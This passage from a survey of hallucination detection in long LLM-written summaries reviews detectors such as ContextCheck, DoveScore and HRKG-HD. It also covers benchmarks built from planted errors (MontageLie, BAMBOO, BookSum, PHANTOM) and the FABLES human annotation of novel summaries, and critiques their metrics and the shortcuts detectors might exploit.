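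Gunjal and Durrett tested rewriting on 726 human-labelled claims from the same collection. Their method asks a language model whether a name is ambiguous and, if so, adds a distinguishing detail such as a profession. Without rewriting, the checker rejected 22 percent of the unsupported claims. With their method it rejected 39 percent, the best result of the three rewriting methods they compared.

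D-FActScore works on Wikipedia because each person has a separate page. In the engineers' report, both pumps appear on the same pages, so a checker would first have to work out which pump each statement is about. Chiang and Lee expect similar difficulty with any source that isn't already sorted by person or object.

### Checking a sentence with the text before it

In *ContextCheck*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) leave each sentence unchanged and give their checker the source, the sentence, and all the output sentences before it. In their example, a response introduces two phones, recommends "the former", and continues, "Its body is made of titanium." The checker has to trace "its" to "the former" and then to the phone's name before it can compare the claim with the product specifications. It labels each sentence as attributable to the source, not attributable, or contradicted.

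ContextCheck is a version of the open model Llama 3.1 8B, which Yin and colleagues trained on 96,000 examples:

- 6,000 sentences from machine-written summaries of broadcast interviews and city council meetings, all of which depend on earlier sentences
- 8,000 examples from RAGTruth, a human-labelled collection of model responses, taken only from responses with at least one such sentence
- 82,000 single statements that stand alone

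Three language models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.0) labelled the first group, and Yin and colleagues kept only the sentences all three agreed on. At most 15 percent of the training data therefore involves references between sentences.

The results below are Macro F1 scores, which average the F1 for faithful sentences and the F1 for unfaithful ones. F1 combines precision and recall into one number. Every test sentence depends on sentences before it.

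| Test sentences from | Labels from | Best open-source rival | ContextCheck | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview summaries | Four language models | 80.1 | 91.4 | 91.7 |
| Council meeting summaries | Four language models | 79.7 | 92.2 | 89.9 |
| RAGTruth | Human annotators | 79.5 | 83.6 | 85.1 |

Averaged over the three sets, ContextCheck scores just over 10 points higher than HallOumi, its strongest single rival. On 14 standard sets of single sentences, the better version of ContextCheck scores 73.5 and the best rival scores 72.8. Training on references therefore made little difference to the checker's performance on ordinary sentences.

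ContextCheck's large gains are on the two sets that language models labelled. On the human-labelled set, it leads the best rival by 4 points. Three of the four labelling models had also labelled ContextCheck's training sentences, which came from the same kinds of text, so ContextCheck had learned from examples very similar to the test sentences. GPT-4.1 also helped label the sets on which it is scored here. The labels seem sound, since they matched the majority verdict of three human annotators in 118 of 120 cases. But Yin and colleagues kept only sentences on which all four models agreed, which probably removed many of the hard ones.

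Two further experiments suggest that the earlier sentences account for only part of the gain. When Yin and colleagues retrained ContextCheck without them, its score on the council meetings fell from 92.2 to 88.6, still about 9 points above the best rival. They also had GPT-5 rewrite the test sentences to resolve every reference. This raised the score of MiniCheck's 7B version on the interviews only from 81.8 to 82.2, which suggests that unresolved references were not the rivals' main problem. The extra context does seem to add about 4 points, but most of ContextCheck's lead must come from something else in its training.

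ContextCheck also needs only one call per sentence, while having a language model rewrite each sentence and then check it takes two. ContextCheck processed 623 sentences in 317 seconds on a single GPU.

ContextCheck should be able to detect error (b), because the previous sentence names the north pump. Error (d) would probably still pass, because the labels cover only agreement with the source. The section on contradictions inside a long output describes checks for that problem. Length could be another obstacle. The summaries of interviews and meetings had at most seven sentences, and the training examples were cut off at 28,000 tokens. A 60-page report at 500 words per page has about 40,000 tokens.

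### Order and cause

In error (c), the summary could read: "The operators shut the intake. The pressure in the main fell. A valve cracked." Each sentence is true and none contains a pronoun. Only the order of the sentences suggests that the operators caused the damage.

Decontextualization does nothing to preserve that suggestion. Choi and colleagues deliberately limit their definition to what makes a sentence true or false, and exclude what it merely implies. One of their standard edits is to delete words such as "therefore", which have nothing to refer to once a sentence stands alone. The prompt in *ElementCheck* (2026) instructs the model to resolve pronouns and "remove some conjunctions". *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* (2025) uses the relations between clauses to choose what to add, but leaves out some relations, such as comparison,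 to keep the new sentence close to the original. These choices are reasonable if the aim is a clear, short claim, but they mean that the link between two claims may be gone before checking starts.

A false link can also be explicit. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence that says Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan. Both halves are true, and D-FActScore would score each one separately as correct. Chiang and Lee left errors of this kind to later work.

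Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark called MontageLie from planted errors of order. It has 1,303 items, about half from books and half from television scripts, each with a human-written summary. GPT-4o-mini did the rewriting, in four steps:

1. Split the summary into separate events and list them in the order in which they happened.
2. Shuffle the list to a chosen degree of disorder.
3. Write the events up one at a time in the new order. At each step the prompt says that the next event took place after everything so far.
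4. Retell both the true summary and the false ones in another narrative style, for instance with flashbacks, without changing what happened when.

The retellings are there because a summary can be faithful without telling events in the order they happened. For example, it can start with the closed intake and then explain that a valve had cracked earlier.

The degree of disorder depends on pairs. A list of $n$ events has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and $\text{Inv}(\pi)$ is the number of pairs that the shuffled order $\pi$ puts the wrong way round:

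$$\text{ShuffleD} = \frac{\text{Inv}(\pi)}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Suppose the water-plant story has a fourth event: (1) a valve cracked, (2) the pressure fell, (3) the operators shut the intake, and (4) the plant replaced the valve. These four events form six pairs.

| Order in the summary | Pairs the wrong way round | ShuffleD | Level in MontageLie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | None | 0 | True summary |
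| 1, 3, 2, 4 | 3–2 | 0.17 | None |
| 2, 3, 1, 4 | 2–1, 3–1 | 0.33 | Hard |
| 3, 2, 1, 4 (error (c)) | 3–2, 3–1, 2–1 | 0.50 | None |
| 4, 3, 1, 2 | 4–3, 4–1, 4–2, 3–1, 3–2 | 0.83 | Easy |

Zheng and colleagues use four difficulty levels, based on the share of event pairs that are wrong: easy (0.80 to 0.90), medium (0.55 to 0.65), hard (0.30 to 0.40) and extremely hard (0.05 to 0.15). Four events form six pairs, so a four-event list fits a level only if two pairs are wrong (hard) or five are wrong (easy). Longer lists can fit any of the four levels.

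ShuffleD measures how far the order has changed, not how misleading the text is. In the second row of the table, a single pair in the wrong order makes it look as if the operators caused the fall in pressure. Swapping two unrelated events would affect the score just as much but might mislead nobody.

### Why finer splitting did worse

Zheng and colleagues tested whether existing checkers score the true summaries above the shuffled ones. The figures are ROC-AUC in percent, where 50 is chance.

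| Checker | What it checks at a time | Easy | Extremely hard | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | Whole text | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-32B as judge | Whole text | 65.8 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| AlignScore | Sentence | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| SummaC, second version | Sentence | 56.5 | 55.7 | 55.9 |
| SummaC, basic version | Sentence | 51.1 | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | Atomic claim | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |

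FActScore does no better than chance at telling a true summary from one that contains the same events in shuffled order. The two summaries yield nearly the same set of atomic claims, and FActScore averages over that set, so the order of the claims doesn't affect the score. Most claims in both summaries are supported, and both get high scores.

The first and last rows of the table are the most useful to compare because both use GPT-4o-mini. The model scores almost 14 points higher when it receives the whole text than when it receives one claim at a time. Most of that gap must come from splitting the text into claims rather than from a weak model.

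Two sentence-level checkers, AlignScore and the second version of SummaC, did slightly better than chance. This may be because a single sentence can hold two events and a word such as "after", so some of the order survives the splitting. But both checkers gave low scores to true and false summaries alike, and ROUGE, which only counts shared words and phrases, averaged about 54, within 3 points of AlignScore. The sentence-level checkers may therefore be reacting to small differences in wording that the rewriting introduced.

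The whole-text judges also did poorly, even on the easy level. All were small or medium-sized models available in 2025, and those whose size is public had at most 70 billion parameters. Within the Qwen3 family, the average rose steadily with model size, from 50.9 for the smallest to 63.5 for the largest. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, so a score of 64 does not establish the limit of what an LLM judge can do.

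### Checking the order of events

Zheng and colleagues' own checker, DoveScore, keeps the splitting and adds a check of the order. It first divides the claims into descriptions, which hold regardless of order, and events. It checks each claim against the source, and then a language model arranges the correct events twice, once in the order that the source gives and once in the order that the summary gives. Let $S_E$ be the share of events that are correct, $S_D$ the share of descriptions that are correct, and $\alpha$ the share of all claims that are events. The agreement in order, $S_{EO}$, is 1 minus the ShuffleD between the two arrangements. The total is

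$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha \cdot S_E \cdot S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\cdot S_D$$

For the four water-plant events in the order given in error (c), $S_E$ is 1 and $S_{EO}$ is 0.5. If the summary also has two correct descriptions, $\alpha$ is 4/6 and the score is 0.67. The same summary would score 1 on FActScore.

On MontageLie, DoveScore averaged 65.3, almost 15 points above FActScore with the same language model. It beat GPT-4o-mini's judgment of the whole text by only 1 point, and on the extremely hard level it scored 57.9, slightly below both whole-text judges in the table. Zheng and colleagues think the event-ordering step most needs improvement. They have the model sort the whole list at once because comparing events pair by pair would take many more calls.

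On long texts, DoveScore has the same weakness as the mean. If the 250-sentence summary contains 200 events and error (c) reverses the order of three of them, 3 of 19,900 pairs are wrong. $S_{EO}$ is then 0.9998, and the summary passes. A person would need the list of reversed pairs to find the error.

DoveScore also doesn't check causes directly. It relies on reversed order often suggesting a false cause. A summary could keep all the events in their true order and still wrongly say that the pressure fell because of a strike at the plant next door. If the strike did happen before the pressure fell, every part of the formula would come out at 1.

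### Comparing graphs of facts

*Hallucination Detection in Long-Form Text Generated by LLMs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents HRKG-HD, a method that connects the facts in a text before checking them. (This is a different group from the one behind *Lost in Stories*.) The method needs no source to check against. It has a language model answer the same prompt six times and looks for facts in the first answer that don't fit the other five.

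The "hyper-relational" in its full name means that each fact adds qualifiers to the three-part form, or triple, used in an ordinary knowledge graph. For example, the triple (plant, replaced, north pump) could have qualifiers giving the time as March and the reason as wear. Each fact becomes a point in the graph, with lines to its entities and qualifiers, so two facts from distant paragraphs are connected if they share a pump or a date. A neural network then passes information along these lines, so each fact's numerical representation depends partly on its neighbours.

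The method compares two answers by pairing facts that have the same subject, a similar relation and at least one kind of qualifier in common, then measuring how similar the rest of each pair is. If a fact has no match, the method uses a language model instead. It flags any sentence whose facts score too low.

The same paper introduces a benchmark, LHD, of 300 encyclopedia-style articles that a language model wrote under instructions to link many facts across paragraphs. Three annotators checked every sentence against Wikipedia and other sources. The articles average only 644 tokens, about a page, so "long-form" here means something much shorter than a 60-page report. But they are densely connected, scoring 29.4 on a measure of long-range dependency, compared with 7.5 for articles of similar length that an older model, GPT-3.5, wrote without those instructions. Part of the difference may come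 from the change of model.

On single sentences from LHD, HRKG-HD reached an F1 of 72.4, compared with 66.2 for the next-best method, which uses a graph of plain triples. The gap is widest, at 77.5 to 67.2, when an error is three or more steps away in the graph from the facts that bear on it. For errors with no such connection, HRKG-HD ties with several other methods at 62.0. A method that connects distant facts should produce this pattern. However, Li, Chen and colleagues count the steps in the same kind of graph that HRKG-HD uses, which may favour it.

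A more serious problem is that 91 percent of the sentences in LHD are non-factual. HRKG-HD classifies 74.3 percent of the sentences correctly, while a program that flagged every sentence would be right 91 percent of the time. The benchmark can still show which of two methods better distinguishes factual from non-factual sentences, but it provides little evidence of how HRKG-HD would perform on a mostly correct summary, where false alarms are the main difficulty.

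Li, Chen and colleagues never trained the neural network that passes information through the graph, so it is hard to explain why replacing it with a simpler one that ignores connection types lowered the F1 on LHD from 72.4 to 51.5. Removing the qualifiers instead lowered it to 58.2, which is easier to understand, since a fact without its date or place can match almost anything.

Because HRKG-HD compares answers with each other, it can find only errors that vary between answers. Page 4 of the engineers' report states plainly that the plant installed a new north pump, and a model may overlook page 51 in all six summaries, which would then agree on error (a). Error (c) is easier to detect if the events have dates, because the graph can store a date as a qualifier and a wrong date would differ from those in the other summaries. If the summary only implies the order, as in the three short sentences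 about the intake, the pressure and the valve, the graph doesn't record it, so there is nothing to compare.

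## BAMBOO and other tests built from planted errors

To test a detector, researchers need texts whose errors they already know. Finding the natural errors in a 250-sentence summary requires checking it against the whole 60-page report, and even a careful reader can miss some. Starting with a correct text and adding errors takes much less work. Zheng and colleagues did this for MontageLie by shuffling events. Other planted-error tests for long texts use simpler changes, where a language model alters a few words, rewrites a sentence or invents a new one.

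### SenHallu and AbsHallu

*BAMBOO* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of ten datasets for testing language models on long texts, with tasks that range from answering questions about meetings to completing code. Two of them, SenHallu and AbsHallu, test whether a model can detect hallucinations. Each has 200 examples with prompts of up to 4,000 tokens ("4k") and another 200 with prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens ("16k").

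Every example pairs a research paper on language processing with a hypothesis about it. Dong and colleagues used only papers from 2023, so the models they tested were unlikely to have seen them in training. ChatGPT made the false hypotheses by changing a few words in correct ones or inserting a made-up sentence. The names suggest that a SenHallu hypothesis is a single sentence and an AbsHallu hypothesis is a whole abstract.

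The task has the form of an entailment problem, with the paper as premise, and the model must classify the hypothesis as entailed or contradicted by the paper. Dong and colleagues prompted five general language models (ChatGPT, Claude 2 and three small open models) and tested no entailment models, so the results don't apply to SummaC, AlignScore and similar checkers. Offering only two answers may have made the task harder. A paper usually neither supports nor contradicts an invented sentence, so a model that applies "contradicts" literally may not flag it.

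Dong and colleagues report precision, recall and F1, and recall is close to 100 percent almost everywhere. That looks as if the models found nearly every hallucination, but it means the opposite. Dong and colleagues explain the low precision by saying that the models failed to catch hallucinations. This makes sense only if "supported" is the positive answer, because a false hypothesis that passes then counts as a false positive. They also give random guessing a precision of 50 percent, so half the hypotheses must be true. A model that always answers "supported" then has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of

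$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot 0.5 \cdot 1}{0.5 + 1} = 0.667$$

An F1 of 66.7 percent is therefore what a detector scores if it detects nothing. With 100 true and 100 false hypotheses, precision $P$ and recall $R$ also determine how many of the false ones a model caught:

$$\text{caught} = 100 - 100R \cdot \frac{1-P}{P}$$

On the 16k level of SenHallu, Claude 2 had 67.3 percent precision and 99 percent recall. It accepted 99 of the 100 true hypotheses and about 48 of the 100 false ones, so it caught about 52 of the false ones. The table applies the same calculation to all five models.

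| Model (16k level) | SenHallu F1 | False hypotheses caught, of 100 | AbsHallu F1 | False hypotheses caught, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 80.2 | 52 | 72.5 | 24 |
| ChatGPT | 76.7 | 41 | 71.4 | 20 |
| Vicuna (7B) | 70.2 | 28 | 67.3 | 5 |
| ChatGLM2 (6B) | 69.2 | 11 | 66.7 | 2 |
| LongChat (7B) | 66.9 | 1 | 66.9 | 1 |
| Always "supported" | 66.7 | 0 | 66.7 | 0 |

Claude 2 scored an F1 of 72.5 on AbsHallu even though it accepted three quarters of the false hypotheses. Apart from Vicuna on SenHallu, no model rejected more than one true hypothesis in 100. By contrast, nearly all the mistakes made on long summaries by the sentence-level detectors that Emery and colleagues tested were false alarms.

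If AbsHallu hypotheses are whole abstracts, their length may explain why they are harder. A model that judges the abstract as a whole will probably miss one altered detail among several correct sentences. Averaging sentence scores dilutes an error in the same way.

F1 can also hide large differences between detectors, even when only one of them would be of any use to an editor. Dong and colleagues tried placing the instructions before the paper, after it, or at both ends. With the instructions before the paper, Vicuna accepted every hypothesis on the 16k level of SenHallu and scored 66.7. With the instructions at both ends, on the 4k level, it also scored 66.7, but it caught about 66 of the 100 false hypotheses and wrongly rejected 33 true ones.

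### Whether the sets need long context

Dong and colleagues intended BAMBOO to require a model to relate information from across a long text, but the hallucination sets are not very long. Even at the 16k level, the average input is about 4,650 words, or some 6,400 tokens. At 500 words per page, that is roughly a sixth of the water-plant report.

Longer papers made the task harder, though perhaps not by much. At the 4k level, where the papers are half as long as at the 16k level, Claude 2 caught 57 false hypotheses in SenHallu and 29 in AbsHallu, compared with 52 and 24 at 16k. ChatGPT caught 55 and 26 at 4k, compared with 41 and 20 at 16k. Each set has only 100 false hypotheses, so a difference of five could easily be chance, and even ChatGPT's drop of 14 in SenHallu is of borderline statistical significance.

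Dong and colleagues also shortened the input on five of BAMBOO's datasets, using a different method for each. For SenHallu, they kept only the introduction of each paper. Shortening mostly made ChatGPT's results worse, while Vicuna's tended to improve, perhaps because Vicuna performed poorly on long prompts. A lower score on SenHallu would show that some of the evidence lies outside the introduction, but not that a model has to relate distant passages, because the missing evidence could still be in a single place.

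Some of the false hypotheses may depend on distant parts of a paper, but there is no particular reason to expect that many do, because they all came from small edits and inserted sentences.

Dong and colleagues doubted that length was the main difficulty. On three of BAMBOO's other datasets, they gave ChatGPT and Vicuna only the passages that contained the answer. Most scores improved only slightly, and the models tended to repeat the same mistakes. Dong and colleagues concluded that the models had more trouble reasoning about the evidence than finding it.

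Claude 2 and the 2023 version of ChatGPT are long obsolete, and nobody seems to have published scores for current models on SenHallu or AbsHallu. The documentation for LOOM-Scope, a toolkit for running long-context benchmarks, reports a re-run of both sets at the 4k level. The F1 scores of 68.6 and 66.2 are close to the original 68.1 and 66.4, but the re-run used the same model, ChatGLM2, which approved almost everything the first time. New scores would also be hard to interpret, because the *BAMBOO* data and prompts are public and papers that were new in 2023 have had years to enter training data. A current model could recognise an altered sentence because it has memorised the original.

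### Errors planted in book summaries

For *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*, Siyi Liu and colleagues took 7,457 chapters and their summaries from BookSum, a collection of books with summaries by experts. The chapters average 5,101 tokens and the summaries 505. They had GPT-4o plant one error in about half of the summaries, either by adding a sentence on the same topic with invented information or by rewriting one sentence so that it "utterly contradicts" the original. They set aside 950 summaries for testing and used most of the rest for training.

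No human checked that the planted errors were errors, because Liu and colleagues considered reading the chapters too laborious and expensive. Instead, they measured perplexity, which is low when a language model can predict the text well. Average perplexity fell slightly after the errors were added, from 18.52 to 18.26, and they took this as a sign of high quality. But perplexity measures fluency, so a sentence that GPT-4o had failed to make false would also pass this check.

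The drop in perplexity could even point to a problem with the test. A sentence of about 25 tokens makes up only a twentieth of a summary, so the planted sentence would need a perplexity of about 14 to lower the average by that much, if nothing else changed. A detector might then learn to look for a smooth, machine-written sentence among an expert's less predictable ones, without comparing the summary with the chapter.

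The detector that Liu and colleagues trained on this data works around the 512-token limit of small encoder models such as BERT, which turn text into numerical vectors. It has four steps:

1. Split the chapter and the summary into chunks of fixed length.
2. Run the encoder on each chunk separately and keep one vector for the whole chunk.
3. Put the vectors in a row, with a marker between chapter and summary, and apply an attention layer, which lets each chunk's vector draw on all the others.
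4. Pool the results into a single vector and classify the summary as hallucinated or not.

Splitting the text into chunks saves a lot of computation. An average chapter and summary total 5,606 tokens, so comparing every token with every other takes about 31 million comparisons. With 11 chunks of up to 512 tokens, it takes 2.9 million comparisons within chunks and only 121 between chunks.

The third step is also relevant to discourse-level errors, because distant parts of the source can affect the verdict together. The chunks with pages 4 and 51 of the water-plant report would both reach the attention layer, whereas SummaC and AlignScore compare each chunk with the summary separately. But each vector represents about a page of text and may lose a detail such as which pump the plant reinstalled. Liu and colleagues did not test the encoder on anything longer than these chapters.

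The reported balanced accuracy was 67.2 percent for the encoder and 57.4 percent for GPT-4o-mini with a prompt that described the task. RefChecker, which uses GPT-4o-mini to extract claims from the summary and check each one against the chapter, reached 54.0 percent.

The encoder's balanced accuracy of 67.2 doesn't fit its other published figures. If correct summaries are the positive class, as in BAMBOO, the precision and recall of GPT-4o-mini and RefChecker reproduce their published balanced accuracies exactly. The same calculation gives 58.5 for the encoder. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, another measure of how well verdicts match labels, is 0.26, which implies a balanced accuracy of at most about 63 on a nearly balanced test set. The encoder produces a score that needs a cutoff, so different cutoffs might explain some of the mismatch. Its lead over GPT-4o-mini could be from 1 to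 10 points.

The table shows what the published precision and recall imply for all six methods. Liu and colleagues trained Longformer and HAT, two models designed for long texts, on the same data as the encoder.

| Method | Correct summaries passed | Planted errors caught | Balanced accuracy | Summaries per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk encoder | 73% | 44% | 58.5 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 79% | 36% | 57.4 | 0.8 |
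| RefChecker | 51% | 57% | 54.0 | 0.15 |
| AlignScore | 60% | 45% | 52.5 | 1.4 |
| HAT | 71% | 31% | 50.7 | 41.0 |
| Longformer | 87% | 12% | 50.0 | 18.2 |

On this reading, RefChecker caught the most planted errors but also rejected half of the correct summaries, as expected if one failed claim is enough to reject a summary. When GPT-4o-mini received the whole text, it approved too much, as ChatGPT and Claude 2 had done on BAMBOO. Liu and colleagues conclude that splitting a text into claims may work less well when the source is long. The comparison supports this somewhat, because both methods use the same model. However, the gap is only about 3 points, and a more lenient rule for combining RefChecker's verdicts might close it.

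The encoder's clearest advantage is speed, as it runs more than 20 times as fast as GPT-4o-mini. Its accuracy is harder to compare, because it was trained on 5,653 examples produced in the same way as the test set, while GPT-4o-mini was given none. Longformer and HAT were trained on the same examples and still did no better than chance, so the data can't contain a shortcut that every model learns. Testing the encoder on the summaries without the chapters would show whether it had learned one.

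### PHANTOM

Ji, Seyler and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM*, built a benchmark for questions about financial documents, where a wrong figure can be expensive. The sources are filings with the SEC, the American securities regulator, such as annual reports and the documents that companies send to shareholders before a vote. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, describe how Ji and colleagues made the examples:

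1. Take a chunk of about 500 tokens from a filing.
2. Have the open model Llama 3.3 70B write a question about it, a faithful answer and a hallucinated one.
3. Have human experts validate some of these.
4. Surround the chunk with real text from filings until the whole is between 2,000 and 30,000 tokens long, with the chunk at the beginning, in the middle or at the end.

With this design, researchers can ask the same question with the same answers at different context lengths, so any change in a detector's score must come from the added text. Ji and colleagues found that models without special training had severe difficulty detecting hallucinations in long contexts. Detection got worse as the contexts grew, but fine-tuning a small model on PHANTOM-style data substantially improved its detection.

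The added text makes the evidence harder to find, but the evidence is still in one place. A detector that found the right 500 tokens could ignore the other 29,500. PHANTOM therefore tests long-distance search, which matters for any long document, but hardly tests whether a detector can relate two distant passages. The design doesn't deliberately produce errors like (a), in which one passage overrides another. Text added from a filing might produce one by accident, for example if a company corrects a figure later in the same report, and the label would then be wrong.

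The errors are also mostly of one kind. Ji and colleagues classified 81.3 percent of them as misrepresenting the source, 17.9 percent as unverifiable from it, and 0.8 percent as contradictions.

### Length as a shortcut

Chen and colleagues compared 15,443 answer pairs from PHANTOM, each with one faithful and one hallucinated answer to the same question. They wanted to know how the two differ on the surface, so they used no detector.

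| Words per answer | Shortest | Lowest quarter ends at | Median | Highest quarter starts at | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1 | 2 | 25 | 55 | 35.0 |
| Hallucinated | 28 | 55 | 67 | 88 | 76.5 |

Three quarters of the hallucinated answers have at least 55 words, and three quarters of the faithful ones have at most 55. A program that flagged every answer longer than 55 words would be right about three times in four without checking the filings. It could also safely accept any answer of fewer than 28 words, because no hallucinated answer is that short, while more than half of the faithful ones are. Many of these short answers are probably just a figure or a name copied from the filing, while a model that has to invent something plausible writes a sentence or two around it.

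The share of an answer's three-word sequences that also appear in the source is another, less obvious sign of hallucination. Hallucinated answers fall in a narrow middle range, with half between 24 and 45 percent. Faithful answers tend towards the extremes, either copying the filing almost word for word or paraphrasing so freely that little overlap remains. A simple cutoff would wrongly reject the free paraphrases, but a trained model can learn a middle range as easily as a cutoff.

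None of this proves that any detector relies on length. A model that is only prompted hasn't seen PHANTOM's labels, so it can't have learned from them that long answers are usually wrong, but a model fine-tuned on PHANTOM could have. Some of the improvement from fine-tuning may therefore come from using answer length, and that part would disappear on a set where faithful and hallucinated answers are equally long. Length is less of a problem in the BookSum data, because one added sentence lengthens a 505-token summary by only about 5 percent. It is more of a problem in SenHallu if the hypotheses are single sentences, since inserting another would roughly double the length.

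Length can predict hallucination labels even when no errors have been planted. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines short answers that two small open models gave to trivia and encyclopedia questions. It reports that simple statistics, such as the mean length of a model's answers, matched or beat elaborate detectors, including semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning.

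The labels were part of the problem. Researchers had often labelled an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE score against a reference answer was below 0.3. A correct answer written as a long sentence can score below that threshold against a two-word reference because so few of its words match. On 200 answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE and an LLM judge disagreed, ROUGE's agreement with human annotators was 0.14 and the judge's was 0.72. Detectors' scores also depended on the labels. In one case, the ROC-AUC of a perplexity-based detector fell from 85 with ROUGE labels to 58 with the judge's.

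Changing only the suspected cue can expose such shortcuts. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) did this for detectors that examine a model's written reasoning. One test replaced the final answer with the correct one but kept the reasoning, including its mistakes. Another removed the steps that state the answer. Neither change should much affect a detector that judges the reasoning, but according to Chen and colleagues, several detectors relied on the answer. Zollicoffer and colleagues also found that a light scorer, based on features such as changes in hedging and step length, could compete with more complex detectors. An equivalent test for PHANTOM would pad the faithful answers with true details until both kinds of answer are the same length.

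### The case for and against planted errors

The main advantage of planted errors is that researchers know where they are, so they can calculate recall exactly and check whether a detector flags the right sentence. They can't calculate exact recall for natural errors, because the total leaves out any that the annotators missed. Chen and colleagues cite MedHal-Loc, a benchmark of planted errors in medical statements, on which detectors with competitive F1 scores did not always locate the error correctly. SenHallu, AbsHallu and the BookSum set require only one verdict for the whole text, so a detector can give the right verdict for the wrong reason.

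Planting errors also lets researchers vary one factor at a time, which is rarely possible with natural errors. PHANTOM varies the position of the evidence, and MontageLie varies the degree of disorder.

The labels in these tests can be wrong, because an attempt to plant an error may fail. Chen and colleagues had a generator try to write nine types of hallucinated answer to each of 454 PHANTOM questions. A separate verification step found hallucinations in 3,654 of the 4,086 answers, so about one in ten contained none. The attempts failed most often for PHANTOM-style hallucinations (a third) and wrong names or entities (a fifth), while every attempt to add an unsupported inference succeeded. If one in ten attempts to plant an error in BookSum had also failed, a perfect detector would seem to miss a tenth of the errors. The unaltered texts can be mislabelled too, since an expert who summarises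 a novel may get something wrong.

Planted errors are also mostly local, because local edits are the easiest to request. "Change the figure in this sentence" is a clear instruction, and the result is easy to verify. Planting an error like (a) on purpose requires a source in which one page overrides another, and whoever plants the error has to notice this. An edit can also produce such an error by chance. If the correct summary says "The old north pump is in use", changing "old" to "new" gives exactly error (a). But an edit is just as likely to change "north" to "east", which doesn't give error (a) because the engineers never mention an east pump.

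A detector's score depends heavily on the type of error. The LLM-based detector that Chen and colleagues examined missed 7 percent of wrong numbers and 5 percent of invented regulatory details, but 38 percent of reasoning errors and 47 percent of PHANTOM-style hallucinations. It would therefore score far better on a benchmark made up mainly of altered numbers than on one made up of faulty inferences. For most error types, the further an answer departed from the correct one or from the source's wording, the more likely the detector was to miss it. Context length made no clear difference, with miss rates between 19 and 24 percent in every length group. This conflicts with Ji and colleagues' findings for PHANTOM as a whole, possibly because the errors and detectors were different.

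Chen and colleagues then raised the detector's accuracy from 80.2 to 95.6 percent by prompting it to decide whether an answer is hallucinated before naming the type. But the prompt includes the correct answer, which nobody has when checking a new document. And since 89 percent of the verified test answers are hallucinated, flagging every answer would be 89 percent accurate.

*UHGEval* (2023) makes a more basic objection, that hallucinations written on request differ from those a model produces spontaneously. Its example is HaluEval, a benchmark whose prompt tells the model to misunderstand the question. A model that follows this instruction could have answered correctly but gives a wrong answer because it was told to, whereas the model made error (a) in the water-plant summary because it failed to take account of page 51.

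Planted errors differ from a model's own errors in how well the surrounding text fits them. A model that wrongly writes that the new pump is in use will go on to write that the plant has a modern north side and needs fewer spare parts, so the whole summary will be consistent with the mistake. The text around a planted error comes from the correct version, so it doesn't support the error. If GPT-4o changes "The captain drowns" to "The captain survives" and the next sentence describes the funeral, a detector can find the error without the chapter. Such contradictions are less common in real summaries, so a detector trained on planted errors may learn to depend on contradictions that it will rarely find.

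Half the texts in BAMBOO and BookSum contain an error, which also affects how well the results apply in practice. On SenHallu, Claude 2 flagged about 53 hypotheses, and 52 of them were false. Suppose it checks 1,000 summary sentences, of which only 20 are false. If it still catches 52 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 1 percent of the true sentences, it will flag about 10 false sentences and 10 true ones, so about half its flags will be wrong. The 1 percent is uncertain because it comes from a single true hypothesis that Claude 2 rejected. A rate of 3 percent, which a test with 100 true hypotheses can't rule out, would produce about three false alarms for every error caught.

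## What human readers find in long summaries, and how far their labels can be trusted

Only someone who knows the whole source can find the errors that a model makes on its own. For a novel, that means many hours of reading before checking can start. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoided this delay by hiring people who had already read the book for pleasure.

### Readers who already knew the novel

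Fourteen readers worked on 26 novels averaging about 121,000 tokens. Kim and colleagues chose books from 2023 and 2024 so that the models were unlikely to have seen them, or summaries of them, in training. Five models each summarised every book piece by piece and merged the results into a summary of about 600 tokens. GPT-4 then split the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims and rewrote each claim to stand alone. Kim and colleagues prompted it to keep an event's time, place and cause in the claim where possible, so a false causal link was more likely to survive the split than with a prompt that removes conjunctions.

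Each reader judged every claim about a book, quoted evidence from the text and commented on the summaries. This took about 11 hours per book and paid $200 per book, for a total cost of $5,200. The table gives the percentage of each model's claims that received each verdict.

| Model | Tokens per piece | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
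| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2 | 16.0 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6 | 12.1 | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 4.1 |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7 | 17.2 | 11.5 | 2.7 |

All five models are long out of date, so these rates don't describe current models. Even at 91 percent, many of Claude 3 Opus's summaries would fail the strict definition of faithfulness, because each summary yielded about 23 claims, and on average two of them were not fully supported by the novel.

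Kim and colleagues sorted 205 of the unfaithful claims by subject. Of these, 39 percent misdescribed the state of a character or relationship, 32 percent got an event wrong, and 11 percent got cause and effect wrong. In one causal error, a woman's ex-boyfriend becomes a murder suspect because the killings are meticulous, but in the novel he is suspected because he abused her. The rest were claims about what a character felt or broad statements about the book, such as calling a linear story non-linear.

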